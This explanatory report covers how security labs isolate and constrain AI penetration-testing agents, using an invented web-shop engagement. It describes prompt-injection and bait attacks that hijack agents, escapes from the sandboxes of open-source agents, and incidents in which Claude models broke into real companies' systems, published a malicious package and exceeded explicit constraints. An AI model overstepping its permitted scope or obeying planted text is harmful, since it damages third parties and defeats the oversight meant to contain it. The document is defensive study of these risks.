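# Using AI models as untrusted collaborators in security labs: isolation, separate identities and output checks

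## Why a security lab does not trust its AI model, and how such a system is built

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. A client hires testers, who try to break in using the methods a criminal would use and then report the weaknesses they found, so that the client can fix them before a real attack. Testers call each job an engagement. A contract makes the attack legal. Its most important part from day to day is the scope, a written list of the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and when they may work.

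In an invented example that will recur in this report, a web shop hires a security lab for five days to test its site, shop.example.com, and the 256 internet addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 (written 203.0.113.0/24). *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) lists the usual stages of such a job: reconnaissance, scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, checking what else the break-in gives access to, and writing the report. People used to do nearly all of this, with tools for the separate steps. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built systems in which a large language model carries out most of the stages.

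AI agents are good enough at penetration testing that labs may be tempted to use them. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that completed 91% of 104 practice tasks in web security in its best run with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. It took full control of 12 of 13 practice machines and broke into 4 of the 5 hosts in a simulated company network, where earlier systems had managed 2 at most. Such exercises usually contain a planted weakness, whereas a real web shop may have no weakness to find. Results from commercial engagements are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how agents perform in them. Deng and colleagues thought fully autonomous testing was still distant, though newer versions of the models they used have since come out. They also cite an estimate that the world is short of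 4.7 million security professionals, and a lab that cannot hire enough testers has a reason to let a model do the scanning.

### One command, from the model to the target and back

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or run a program. A lab turns it into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result as more text, and the model chooses again.

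*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve open-source agents of this sort and found that most let a hostile target reach the operator's computer. It also describes the parts of these agents. The orchestrator is the software that runs the loop, holds the settings and secrets, and sends commands out for execution. The worker is the isolated machine or container (a walled-off environment on a shared computer) that runs those commands, and it is normally the only part that touches the target.

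On the first morning of the shop engagement, the orchestrator sends the model its instructions, the scope and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or use a service. This one requests a port scan of 203.0.113.20 to check which services on that machine respond. At this point the request is only text in the orchestrator's memory. The orchestrator applies any rules the lab has written, turns the request into a command line and passes that to the worker, typically a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. Packets reach the client's machine only when the worker runs the command. The worker returns the scan results to the orchestrator, which adds them to the model's next input. That input now includes a line about a web server on port 443, and the model returns another tool call.

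The model never acts directly. Its requests go through the orchestrator and the worker, and at either point the lab can refuse a request, change it or hold it until a person approves it. The output that returns to the model is riskier because part of what the scanner prints comes from the target, such as a server's greeting, a page title or an error message. Whoever controls that text therefore writes part of the model's next input.

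### What "untrusted" means

The lab treats the model as an untrusted collaborator. It uses the model's work, but no safety property of the system depends on the model behaving well. A safety property is a statement such as "no traffic from the worker reaches an address outside 203.0.113.0/24". The lab is trusting the model for that property if any text the model could produce would make the statement false. This is the case when the only barrier is a line in the model's instructions, even if the lab did not intend to trust the model. The lab can avoid this trust by placing a gateway outside the worker that drops all traffic from the worker to addresses outside that range, provided that the gateway works and neither the model nor the worker can change its rules.

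Calling a model "untrusted" describes how the lab designs the system around it and does not imply that the model is malicious. A lab can design its system this way even if it believes, correctly, that its model is well behaved. Web browsers similarly treat every page as untrusted and confine its scripts, because they have no reliable way to identify the few that are harmful.

The lab also trusts the model in some respects but not others. It still relies on the model to find the shop's vulnerabilities, so a confused model will make for a poor test.

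Pasquini and colleagues "assume that the LLM will behave arbitrarily and maliciously" and arrange the other parts of the system to limit the harm. This approach relies mainly on two older ideas from computer security. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task requires. The blast radius is everything that can be damaged if one component fails or an attacker takes it over. For the shop engagement's worker, that means the files on it, any password stored there and every machine it can reach. Removing the passwords and limiting the worker to the client's 256 addresses shrinks the blast radius without requiring a better model.

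The worker can still damage the shop, though. Pasquini and colleagues treat the worker as expendable, which is reasonable because a lab can delete a container and start another. The lab cannot replace the client's order database that way, and the worker needs access to the shop to test it. Isolating the worker therefore does not protect systems within scope from a destructive command. For that, the lab needs another safeguard, such as an approval gate, where an action waits for a person's decision.

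### Three ways the model goes wrong

On the second day the agent reads the shop's product reviews, looking for places where the site mishandles user input. One review tells AI agents to send their notes to an outside address, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads in order to make it follow their instructions. It can happen even when the client is not hostile, because anyone with an account can write a review. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* gives the usual explanation of the weakness, which is that the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream enforces a difference in authority between them.

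Sometimes the model makes mistakes without any attacker involved. The agent may report a serious vulnerability because the shop's web server shows an old version number known to have it, when the shop's staff have already fixed the flaw without changing the number. Or it may mistake the live shop for a test copy and fill it with thousands of fake orders. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of penetration-testing agents and attributed 18% of the failures to forgetting, as when an agent found a password early on but no longer had it when it was needed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's published safety assessment) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes a search of more than a million training transcripts that found a "surprising number" in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

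The model can also go too far when it has its facts right and no one has misled it. Suppose the agent finds a password in a configuration file for the shop's account with a payment provider, a separate company that is outside the scope. The agent logs in anyway because the access would make an impressive finding. Anthropic caught this type of behaviour when monitoring the use of Opus 5 inside the company. The model tried to get round network restrictions and safety filters and, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. An early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved less recklessly than its recent predecessors but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did.

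It is useful to distinguish these failures because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions will not catch a wrong version number or a login that the task did not call for. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a lab should still design for the hostile case, since a system that limits the damage when an adversary steers the model will also limit it when the model takes the same action by mistake. That seems right for damage, but it does not cover false findings. Somebody has to check for those, because they pass through every barrier in the system as ordinary sentences in a report.

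### Why security work is a hard case

Most safeguards that come with language models were developed for chat. T Y and Nath write that these safeguards assume a supervising person, short exchanges, input from trusted sources, and text-only output. A penetration-testing agent breaks all four assumptions because it works through long campaigns largely by itself, reads what the target sends, and produces output that becomes shell commands.

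AI agents used for defense also read text written by attackers. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* retells a case from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point. A firm used AI agents to search its logs for signs of attack. The attackers put a sentence in a free-text field of their web requests asking for logging of a certain address to stop for ten minutes, and the agent reading the logs complied. This is a vendor's second-hand story about an unnamed firm, but the attack requires only that an agent read a log of what strangers send, and web servers routinely keep such logs.

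The agent's tools add to the risk. Someone who hijacks the agent in the shop engagement gets scanners, exploit code and a machine with network access, all ready to run, whereas someone who hijacks an email assistant still has to work out how to do harm with a mailbox.

The work also looks like an intrusion because it is one, carried out with permission. A program that scanned the network at three in the morning and tried default passwords would set off alarms in an ordinary office, but in the shop engagement this is routine. A monitor that searches for attack-like behaviour will flag everything the agent does or, if the lab makes it less sensitive, very little. Permitted attacks differ from forbidden ones mostly in scope, which defines the addresses the agent may attack, the methods it may use and the hours it may work. The lab knows the scope and can enforce it in software without relying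 on the model's judgement.

### Do newer models make the assumption unnecessary?

If models no longer follow instructions planted in text, these precautions could be out of date, and a lab could avoid much of the engineering. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) reprinted, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* went further.

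Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public baseline. It reports on an open contest, supported by AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through planted text. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Every model was hijacked, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general capability only weakly predicted its resistance. On a later benchmark from the same line of work, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with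 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

However, newer models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In the same comparison, which Anthropic ran, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 20.8% for the model before it. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack arrived directly in the chat but 3.77% of the time when it was in content the agent processes, which is most of what a penetration-testing agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

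Anthropic also set attackers who refine their methods against Opus 5 in three kinds of work. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, the results were these:

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40 scenarios broken) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
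| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Of the three rows, coding is closest to what a penetration-testing agent does. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.0056 and *n* = 200, that is about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13, so the successes were clustered, with the model resisting attacks in most scenarios and failing repeatedly in a few. A low average success rate is therefore little reassurance to a lab, which cannot tell beforehand which kind of scenario its client's website will present.

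Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older and different benchmark of strong attacks, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. An agent that reads a shop's pages for five days gives an attacker who plants text there many attempts.

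The zero in the browsing row is the result for the model with two added layers, one that inspects incoming text and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. For Claude Mythos 5, from the same company, 29.7% of browsing attack attempts succeeded without those layers and none succeeded with them. This good result supports building protections around the model. But the layers are detectors and can miss attacks, so a lab should use them but not depend on them for a safety property.

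These attack success rates may not carry over to a real engagement. Those from Dziemian and colleagues overstate the risk in one respect, because attackers could see the agent's whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. The coding test may understate the risk, because its attacker had trained on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. The public bounty that would have let people attack Opus 5 directly was still in preparation when the system card came out. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the finding that attackers who adapt to a defence easily get past some that had advertised a 0% attack success rate. More training does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research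 in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

People disagree about whether prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. The security writer Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in general, although blocking is getting much better in particular cases. A reader replied beneath the post that general impossibility is plausible for today's models, which take in one undifferentiated stream, but that nobody has proved it for every possible design. The lab does not have to settle the question, because some injections still succeed and a single success could be enough in the shop engagement.

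All these benchmarks measure resistance to planted instructions, but security testing poses a further problem of its own. Pasquini and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Cracken, built an attack that contains no explicit instruction to the model. The target displays something that looks like a promising lead, the agent follows it because that is its job, and in doing so it runs the attacker's code on the worker. The researchers report that this succeeded almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test Opus 5, which may do better. But recognizing bait is a different skill from resisting planted instructions, and a tester that avoided everything suspicious would find few vulnerabilities.

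## Defining the scope and checking the test environment before a run

The web shop's contract describes the scope in ordinary language, with phrases like "the client's public website, excluding third-party services". A human tester who is unsure whether that includes the mail server can phone and ask, but a program can't apply such a phrase. The lab therefore has to rewrite the scope as a file that states every permission as an address, a name, a method or a time, so that a program can check whether each of the agent's requests is allowed.

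A commentary in SC Media lists what security teams already write into a scope: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to report any live data the tester runs into, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. For the web shop, the part that software can use might look like this:

```yaml
engagement: web-shop
version: 3
dates: 2027-01-11 to 2027-01-15
time_zone: Europe/London
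anything_not_listed: refuse

allowed:
  addresses: 203.0.113.0/24
  names: shop.example.com

forbidden:
  - pay.example.net     # payment provider, a separate company
  - mail.example.com    # the shop's name, another company's machines

methods:
  scanning: { hours: "00:00-24:00" }
  default_passwords: { hours: "00:00-24:00", tries_per_account: 3 }
  exploiting_a_weakness: { hours: "09:00-17:00", approval: required }
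  reading_customer_data: { approval: required, max_records: 5 }
  changing_or_deleting_data: never
  overloading_a_service: never
  relaying_traffic_out_of_scope: never

stop_if:
  - the worker tries to reach an address not allowed above
  - shop.example.com points to an address outside 203.0.113.0/24
  - a target gives no answer for 10 minutes
  - customer data appears without prior approval
  - a system carries another organisation's name
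  - the shop calls the emergency number

changes:
  who: Ruth Lindqvist, test lead at the lab
  needs: written consent of Omar Haddad, head of IT at the shop
```

The most important line is "anything_not_listed: refuse". Without it, the lab would have to list every system on the internet that the agent must leave alone. With it, the forbidden list is redundant but still guards against a later mistake. If somebody widens the permitted names to everything ending in example.com, the mail server stays off limits, provided the software lets a forbidden entry override a permitted one.

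The file gives both names and addresses because neither is enough alone. Whoever controls a name can point it at a different machine at any time. If a shop moved its site to a hosting company partway through the test, the test would become an attack on that company. So when the agent requests a connection to shop.example.com, the lab's software does its own lookup of the name and confirms that the resulting address is in the permitted range before checking the method and the hour.

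The gateway outside the worker, called an egress proxy, can enforce the addresses, names and hours. Methods are harder to enforce because a request that reads an order and one that deletes it may go to the same address over the same kind of connection, so something has to inspect the command or a person has to approve it. Stop conditions work best as events that a program can observe, such as ten minutes of silence. "Stop if the test is doing harm" leaves the decision to whoever is watching. The condition about another organisation's name still needs a reader, but it is worth having because of the incidents described below.

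Only Lindqvist can change the file, and only with Haddad's consent. The lab keeps the file where neither the agent nor the worker can write to it. If an agent finds a promising server nearby, it can argue for adding it to the file, and Lindqvist then decides whether to issue version 4.

### When the scope was missing and the network was open

All this assumes that the test environment behaves as both parties think it does. In July 2026 Anthropic learned that some of its test environments had not behaved as expected. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents,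 spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, simulated hacking tasks whose goal is to retrieve a hidden string. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the exercises. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the string.

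Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as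 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warned against concluding from this that models are improving. The incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison, and the models had faced different tasks and evidence. Anthropic's later work supported the warning. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays, so its good behaviour in July's account may have been luck.

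The September assessment also added a fourth incident to the July account, bringing the total to seven runs. In this incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic found it in a batch of runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic also withdrew its explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated, and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. It now describes their behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.

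Still, none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A lab can act on that without first determining what the models believed.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company's engineers chose a fictional company name and checked that it belonged to nobody, but missed a little-known real domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver a set of tests, each comprising thousands of simulations or more. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular adds that the model's instructions included the internal addresses where it should find the target. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that no prompt defined the scope, because a model can be told where its target is without being told that everything else is off limits.

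The two companies disagree more seriously about the cause. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and focuses on the name. Anthropic reports a different scenario in each of its first three incidents, and the shared name mattered in only one. A better name check would have protected the company that shared the name, but it would not have stopped the malicious package. The open network was common to all three incidents.

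Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were told. It is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests, and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to clarify how it agrees each test's set-up with customers, and to check domain names before each run because people register new ones all the time. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of the fixes.

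There is little outside confirmation. Irregular promised a white paper on best practices but had not published it when CyberScoop wrote, and it is unclear whether it has since. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, but no METR report on them appeared to be public in early December 2026. Two other METR documents on Anthropic are easy to mistake for a report on the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a company document, without access to anything else, in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's November report concerns how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate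 from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

### What to tell the model about its surroundings

Anthropic's prompt made a false claim about the environment. A model told it has no internet access that then finds a live website has some reason to conclude that the website is simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when a misconfigured network makes the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

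For the September assessment, Anthropic also tested what kind of information changes a model's behaviour. The researchers took transcripts of the incidents, edited what the model saw just before a harmful step, and let it continue. With nothing changed, Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made little difference (67%). A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only. A firm note from the operator that access was prohibited cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real but assumed it had permission to act. When researchers asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

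A reminder of the scope loses its force quickly, though. Researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how long before the harmful step the reminder came:

| Model turns between reminder and harmful step | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An agent in the shop engagement will take hundreds of turns. Judging by these figures, if the scope appears only at the start of its instructions, it will probably have little influence on the model by the second afternoon. The orchestrator can easily add the scope to every input. Even then, the model went ahead in one replay in ten, and Anthropic notes that edited transcripts with partly simulated responses may not reproduce how a model behaves in an intact run.

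The models also needed a working way to end an impossible task. The research model began to stray from its task when the test environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours. In replays where the instructions offered a command for ending an impossible task, with a justification and without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, identified the problem and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run and meanwhile attacked somebody else's machine.

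For the web shop, the instructions could read:

> These are live systems with real customers. Test only shop.example.com and 203.0.113.0/24. Do not contact any other system, even if you can reach it or hold a password for it. If a target stops answering, or you cannot continue within these limits, use the stop command and give your reason. "No weakness found" is an acceptable result.

The last sentence is there because the shop, unlike a practice target, may have no weakness, and an agent under pressure to find one may look for it in neighboring systems.

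Newer models stay within limits more often. Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates probably overstate the everyday risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a different test, from November, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings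 harder to predict. Good instructions and a better model reduce the number of attempts, but a lab can't rely on either to keep the agent off the payment provider's servers.

### Checks before each run

The procedure below draws on Anthropic's requirements for its testing partners and on what went wrong in the incidents. With turnarounds like Irregular's, staff will soon skip a check that takes them half a day. The lab should script the checks and set the orchestrator to start only once they all pass.

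1. **Try every way out, from inside the worker.** The script runs on the worker with the same account and settings as the agent. It tries to reach an outside web server that the lab owns, by name and by bare address, over both the older and the newer version of the internet's addressing system (IPv4 and IPv6). It also tries public name servers, software registries and the lab's own office network. All of these attempts should fail. One connection to a permitted address should succeed, because otherwise a worker with its network cable unplugged would pass the test.

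2. **Look for ways out through the target.** The research model reached the internet by passing its traffic through the machines it had been told to attack, which were themselves connected. A test of the worker's own connections would have missed this. In a practice environment the lab can run the same script on the targets. It cannot cut the shop's servers off from the internet, so there it relies on the scope file's ban on relaying traffic and on checks of the commands themselves.

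3. **Check names and addresses again.** The script looks up every name in the scope file, compares the result with the permitted range and with the previous day's result, and confirms who holds the address registration. A person looks at any change before the run starts.

4. **Check that the targets are up and that stopping works.** Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle, because agents that face a dead target tend to look for another. For the shop, the equivalent is a check that the site responds. The script then issues the agent's stop command and the lab's own emergency stop and confirms that both end the run.

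5. **Compare the instructions with the measurements.** If the agent's instructions mention network access, the statement has to agree with the result of the first check. A script that generates the instructions from the scope file removes one chance for the two to drift apart.

6. **Have both parties sign.** The lab computes a digital fingerprint of the scope file and network rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. Lindqvist and Haddad sign it together with the test results, and the orchestrator compares the fingerprint at every start.

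Anthropic and Irregular needed to look at the result of a connection attempt. Merely signing a statement that the environment was isolated would not have helped, because both would have signed it in good faith.

Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses before the real runs begin. The model does this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

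Before the engagement the lab will probably rehearse on a copy of the shop. This is where it comes closest to repeating Irregular's mistake, because a made-up company name may already belong to somebody, or somebody may register it later. Internet standards reserve names and addresses that avoid this problem. Nobody can register a name ending in .test, and the address ranges 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24 are reserved for documentation, so traffic that escapes to them should reach no one. The shop in the example has a reserved name and reserved addresses for the same reason.

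Reserved names make an exercise look artificial. This is a problem for Irregular, which measures what models would do in realistic conditions and argues that some tests need controlled internet access for that purpose. It matters little to a lab that is only rehearsing, but the lab should start the live engagement with an empty agent memory. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its exercise was simulated, then kept assuming so after it reached the real internet. Notes from a rehearsal could lead an agent to make the same assumption when it tests a working shop.

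### A record that someone can search months later

Checks before a run catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Suppose the lab discovers in April that one version of its worker ignored the network rules for IPv6 traffic. The lab then needs to know which clients' tests ran on that version, and whether the January test of the web shop was among them.

SC Media's commentary proposes that every run leave a dated record, which it compares to a receipt, so that a vendor can answer such questions by looking them up. The fields in this table are the ones it proposes, and the entries are what the lab might store for the shop:

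| Field | Entry for the web shop | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Environment version | Worker image 14, orchestrator 2.3 | Did this run use the faulty build? |
| Network access in effect | 203.0.113.0/24 only; results of the outbound test attached | Could the worker have reached anyone else? |
| Targets | Scope file version 3, with the address each name pointed to at the start | Did a name lead to a stranger's system? |
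| Model and safeguards | Exact model version; which safety filters were on | Did the lab run what the shop had agreed to? |
| Shared or separate | Worker used for this client only | Could another client's test have affected this one? |
| Dates | 11 January, 08:52 to 17:00 | Does the run fall within the period of the fault? |
| Evidence | Reference number of the stored logs | Where can an investigator see what happened? |

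The record is useful only if its second row contains what the outbound test measured. If Anthropic had instead stored the network policy that it and Irregular thought they had, the entry would have been "no internet access", and a search would have cleared all seven runs. SC Media similarly refers to the "effective" network policy.

Anthropic's search shows how much work it takes to find the runs that had an open connection when there is no record to look up. The first pass relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed the batch with the fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, because Anthropic was also looking for unknown problems, and a handful of bad runs among so many is hard to find even with good logs. But a searchable record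 of measured network access would have shown where to begin.

The commentary also proposes two contract clauses for clients. One requires the vendor to notify a client of a serious fault in any environment used for the client's runs, even if the fault was found in another customer's test. The other entitles the client to have its past runs checked against the faulty configuration. The commentary is an opinion column and gives no example of a vendor that already does this. Still, the demands are modest, and a small client like the shop has few other ways to learn about such faults.

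Someone also has to check the record. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything themselves. The payment provider has no contract with the lab and may not know that a test is taking place. Before the first run, the lab and the shop should therefore agree who would tell the provider, and how soon, if the lab's agent strayed into its systems.

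## Isolating the machine on which the model's commands run

The scope file limits which systems the worker may attack, but the worker runs on a computer that belongs to the lab, called the host. If the host is a tester's laptop, it probably stores passwords and other clients' reports, and connects to the office network. An opponent who controls only the target can trick an agent into running hostile code on the worker. How far the opponent gets from there depends mainly on what the worker shares with the host.

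### What the worker shares with the host

The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core program of an operating system. Every other program depends on it to allocate memory, open files and send network traffic, so anyone who controls the kernel controls the whole machine.

The simplest worker is an ordinary process on the host. It shares the host's kernel, files and network connection, and has the same rights as the person who started it, so an attacker who takes it over can immediately read the tester's files. The lab can reduce this risk with kernel rules that confine the process. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes such rules for the programming agent Claude Code, which can write only inside the folder it is working on and has no network access by default.

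A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives its own set of files, network and list of running programs. Docker is the best-known software for running containers. Containers start in seconds and are easy to delete, but they use the host's kernel. An attacker inside one can escape through a flaw in that kernel or through an extra privilege the lab has given the container.

Some containers have their own substitute kernel. One of these, gVisor, handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel, so an attacker can reach much less of the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code for users of its chat service.

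A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Processor features isolate it from the host, so an attacker who controls that kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host, they would have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, which has far fewer points of attack than a full kernel. Small virtual machines, such as those made with Firecracker, simulate very little hardware, so they start quickly and leave even less to attack. Kata packages a small virtual machine so that a lab can manage it like a container.

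A separate physical computer shares no kernel, processor or memory with the lab's other machines. It may still share a network with them, and administrators may use the same passwords on both. It is harder to clean after a takeover, because an attacker with enough privileges may have changed the firmware that starts the machine, which reinstalling the operating system does not replace.

When researchers told leading models to try, the models got out of containers with well-known configuration mistakes, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

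For the shop engagement, a small virtual machine on a server that does nothing else is a reasonable choice. The security company CrowdStrike does something similar with its own offensive agents. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes running each agent system in a dedicated virtual machine, never on a tester's workstation, with containers inside it to separate the agent's tools from untrusted software. CrowdStrike reports that none of these agents has escaped, but it is a vendor describing its own product area. CrowdStrike also replaces anything resembling a production system with a simulation, which the shop's lab cannot do because the shop is paying for a test of the live site.

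### An audit of twelve agents

The June 2026 audit by Pasquini and colleagues shows what happens when the worker and the host share too much. The researchers used seven models across the twelve agents. They kept the default settings, except that they switched on every optional sandbox and filter and changed the standard passwords. They also assumed that the tester wiped the worker after each job. Their opponent controlled only the target and did not know which agent would attack it.

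The opponent first needed to run code on the worker. To measure how often the bait worked, the researchers rebuilt ten of the agents in a common test framework and ran each with six models against three baited targets. The opponent's code ran on the worker in 176 of 180 runs, usually after the model had inspected the bait. In the other four, the model declined to begin a penetration test.

The researchers then worked out what an opponent could do from the worker in each of the twelve agents:

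| What the opponent gained | Agents affected, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Use of the worker against any target, despite the agent's own restrictions | 12 |
| Secrets, such as the key to the model provider's service | 11 |
| A lasting foothold that survives a wipe of the worker | 10 |
| Some access to the host | 10 |
| Full code execution on the host | 8 |

Three of the twelve agents have no sandbox, so the opponent was on the host as soon as the bait worked. The opponent escaped from seven of the nine sandboxed agents and gained full code execution on the host in five of those cases. The paper describes six of the seven escapes. For the seventh, PentestGPT, a summary table lists code execution on the host, but the paper doesn't explain how the opponent got there. The researchers found no reliable way to reach the host from the other two, Artemis and STRIX.

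The documented escapes exploited mistakes in how the developers had assembled the system, and none needed a flaw in the kernel. A few of these mistakes recurred. Some agents ran the orchestrator and the worker in the same container, which put the orchestrator's keys within the opponent's reach. Others gave the container far more privileges than its tools required, sometimes for convenience. DarkMoon, for example, gave its worker access to Docker's control channel, and a program that can send commands to Docker effectively controls the host.

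Several agents also mounted host folders in the container, giving the worker direct read and write access to them. Developers do this to get reports to the tester, but it becomes dangerous when the orchestrator later loads code or settings from the same folder, because the worker can then change what the orchestrator does. In some systems the worker could also reach the orchestrator over the network, and the orchestrator accepted commands without checking who had sent them.

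Seven of the twelve agents had built-in restrictions on commands or targets. These restrictions applied only to the model's requests, not to the worker's actions, so they had no effect once the opponent was giving the worker orders directly.

Most of the researchers work for Cracken, which sells its own AI security-testing platform and so gains when rival tools look unsafe. Its platform was not among the twelve audited agents. But those agents are open source and the paper identifies the exact version of each, so other people can check the findings.

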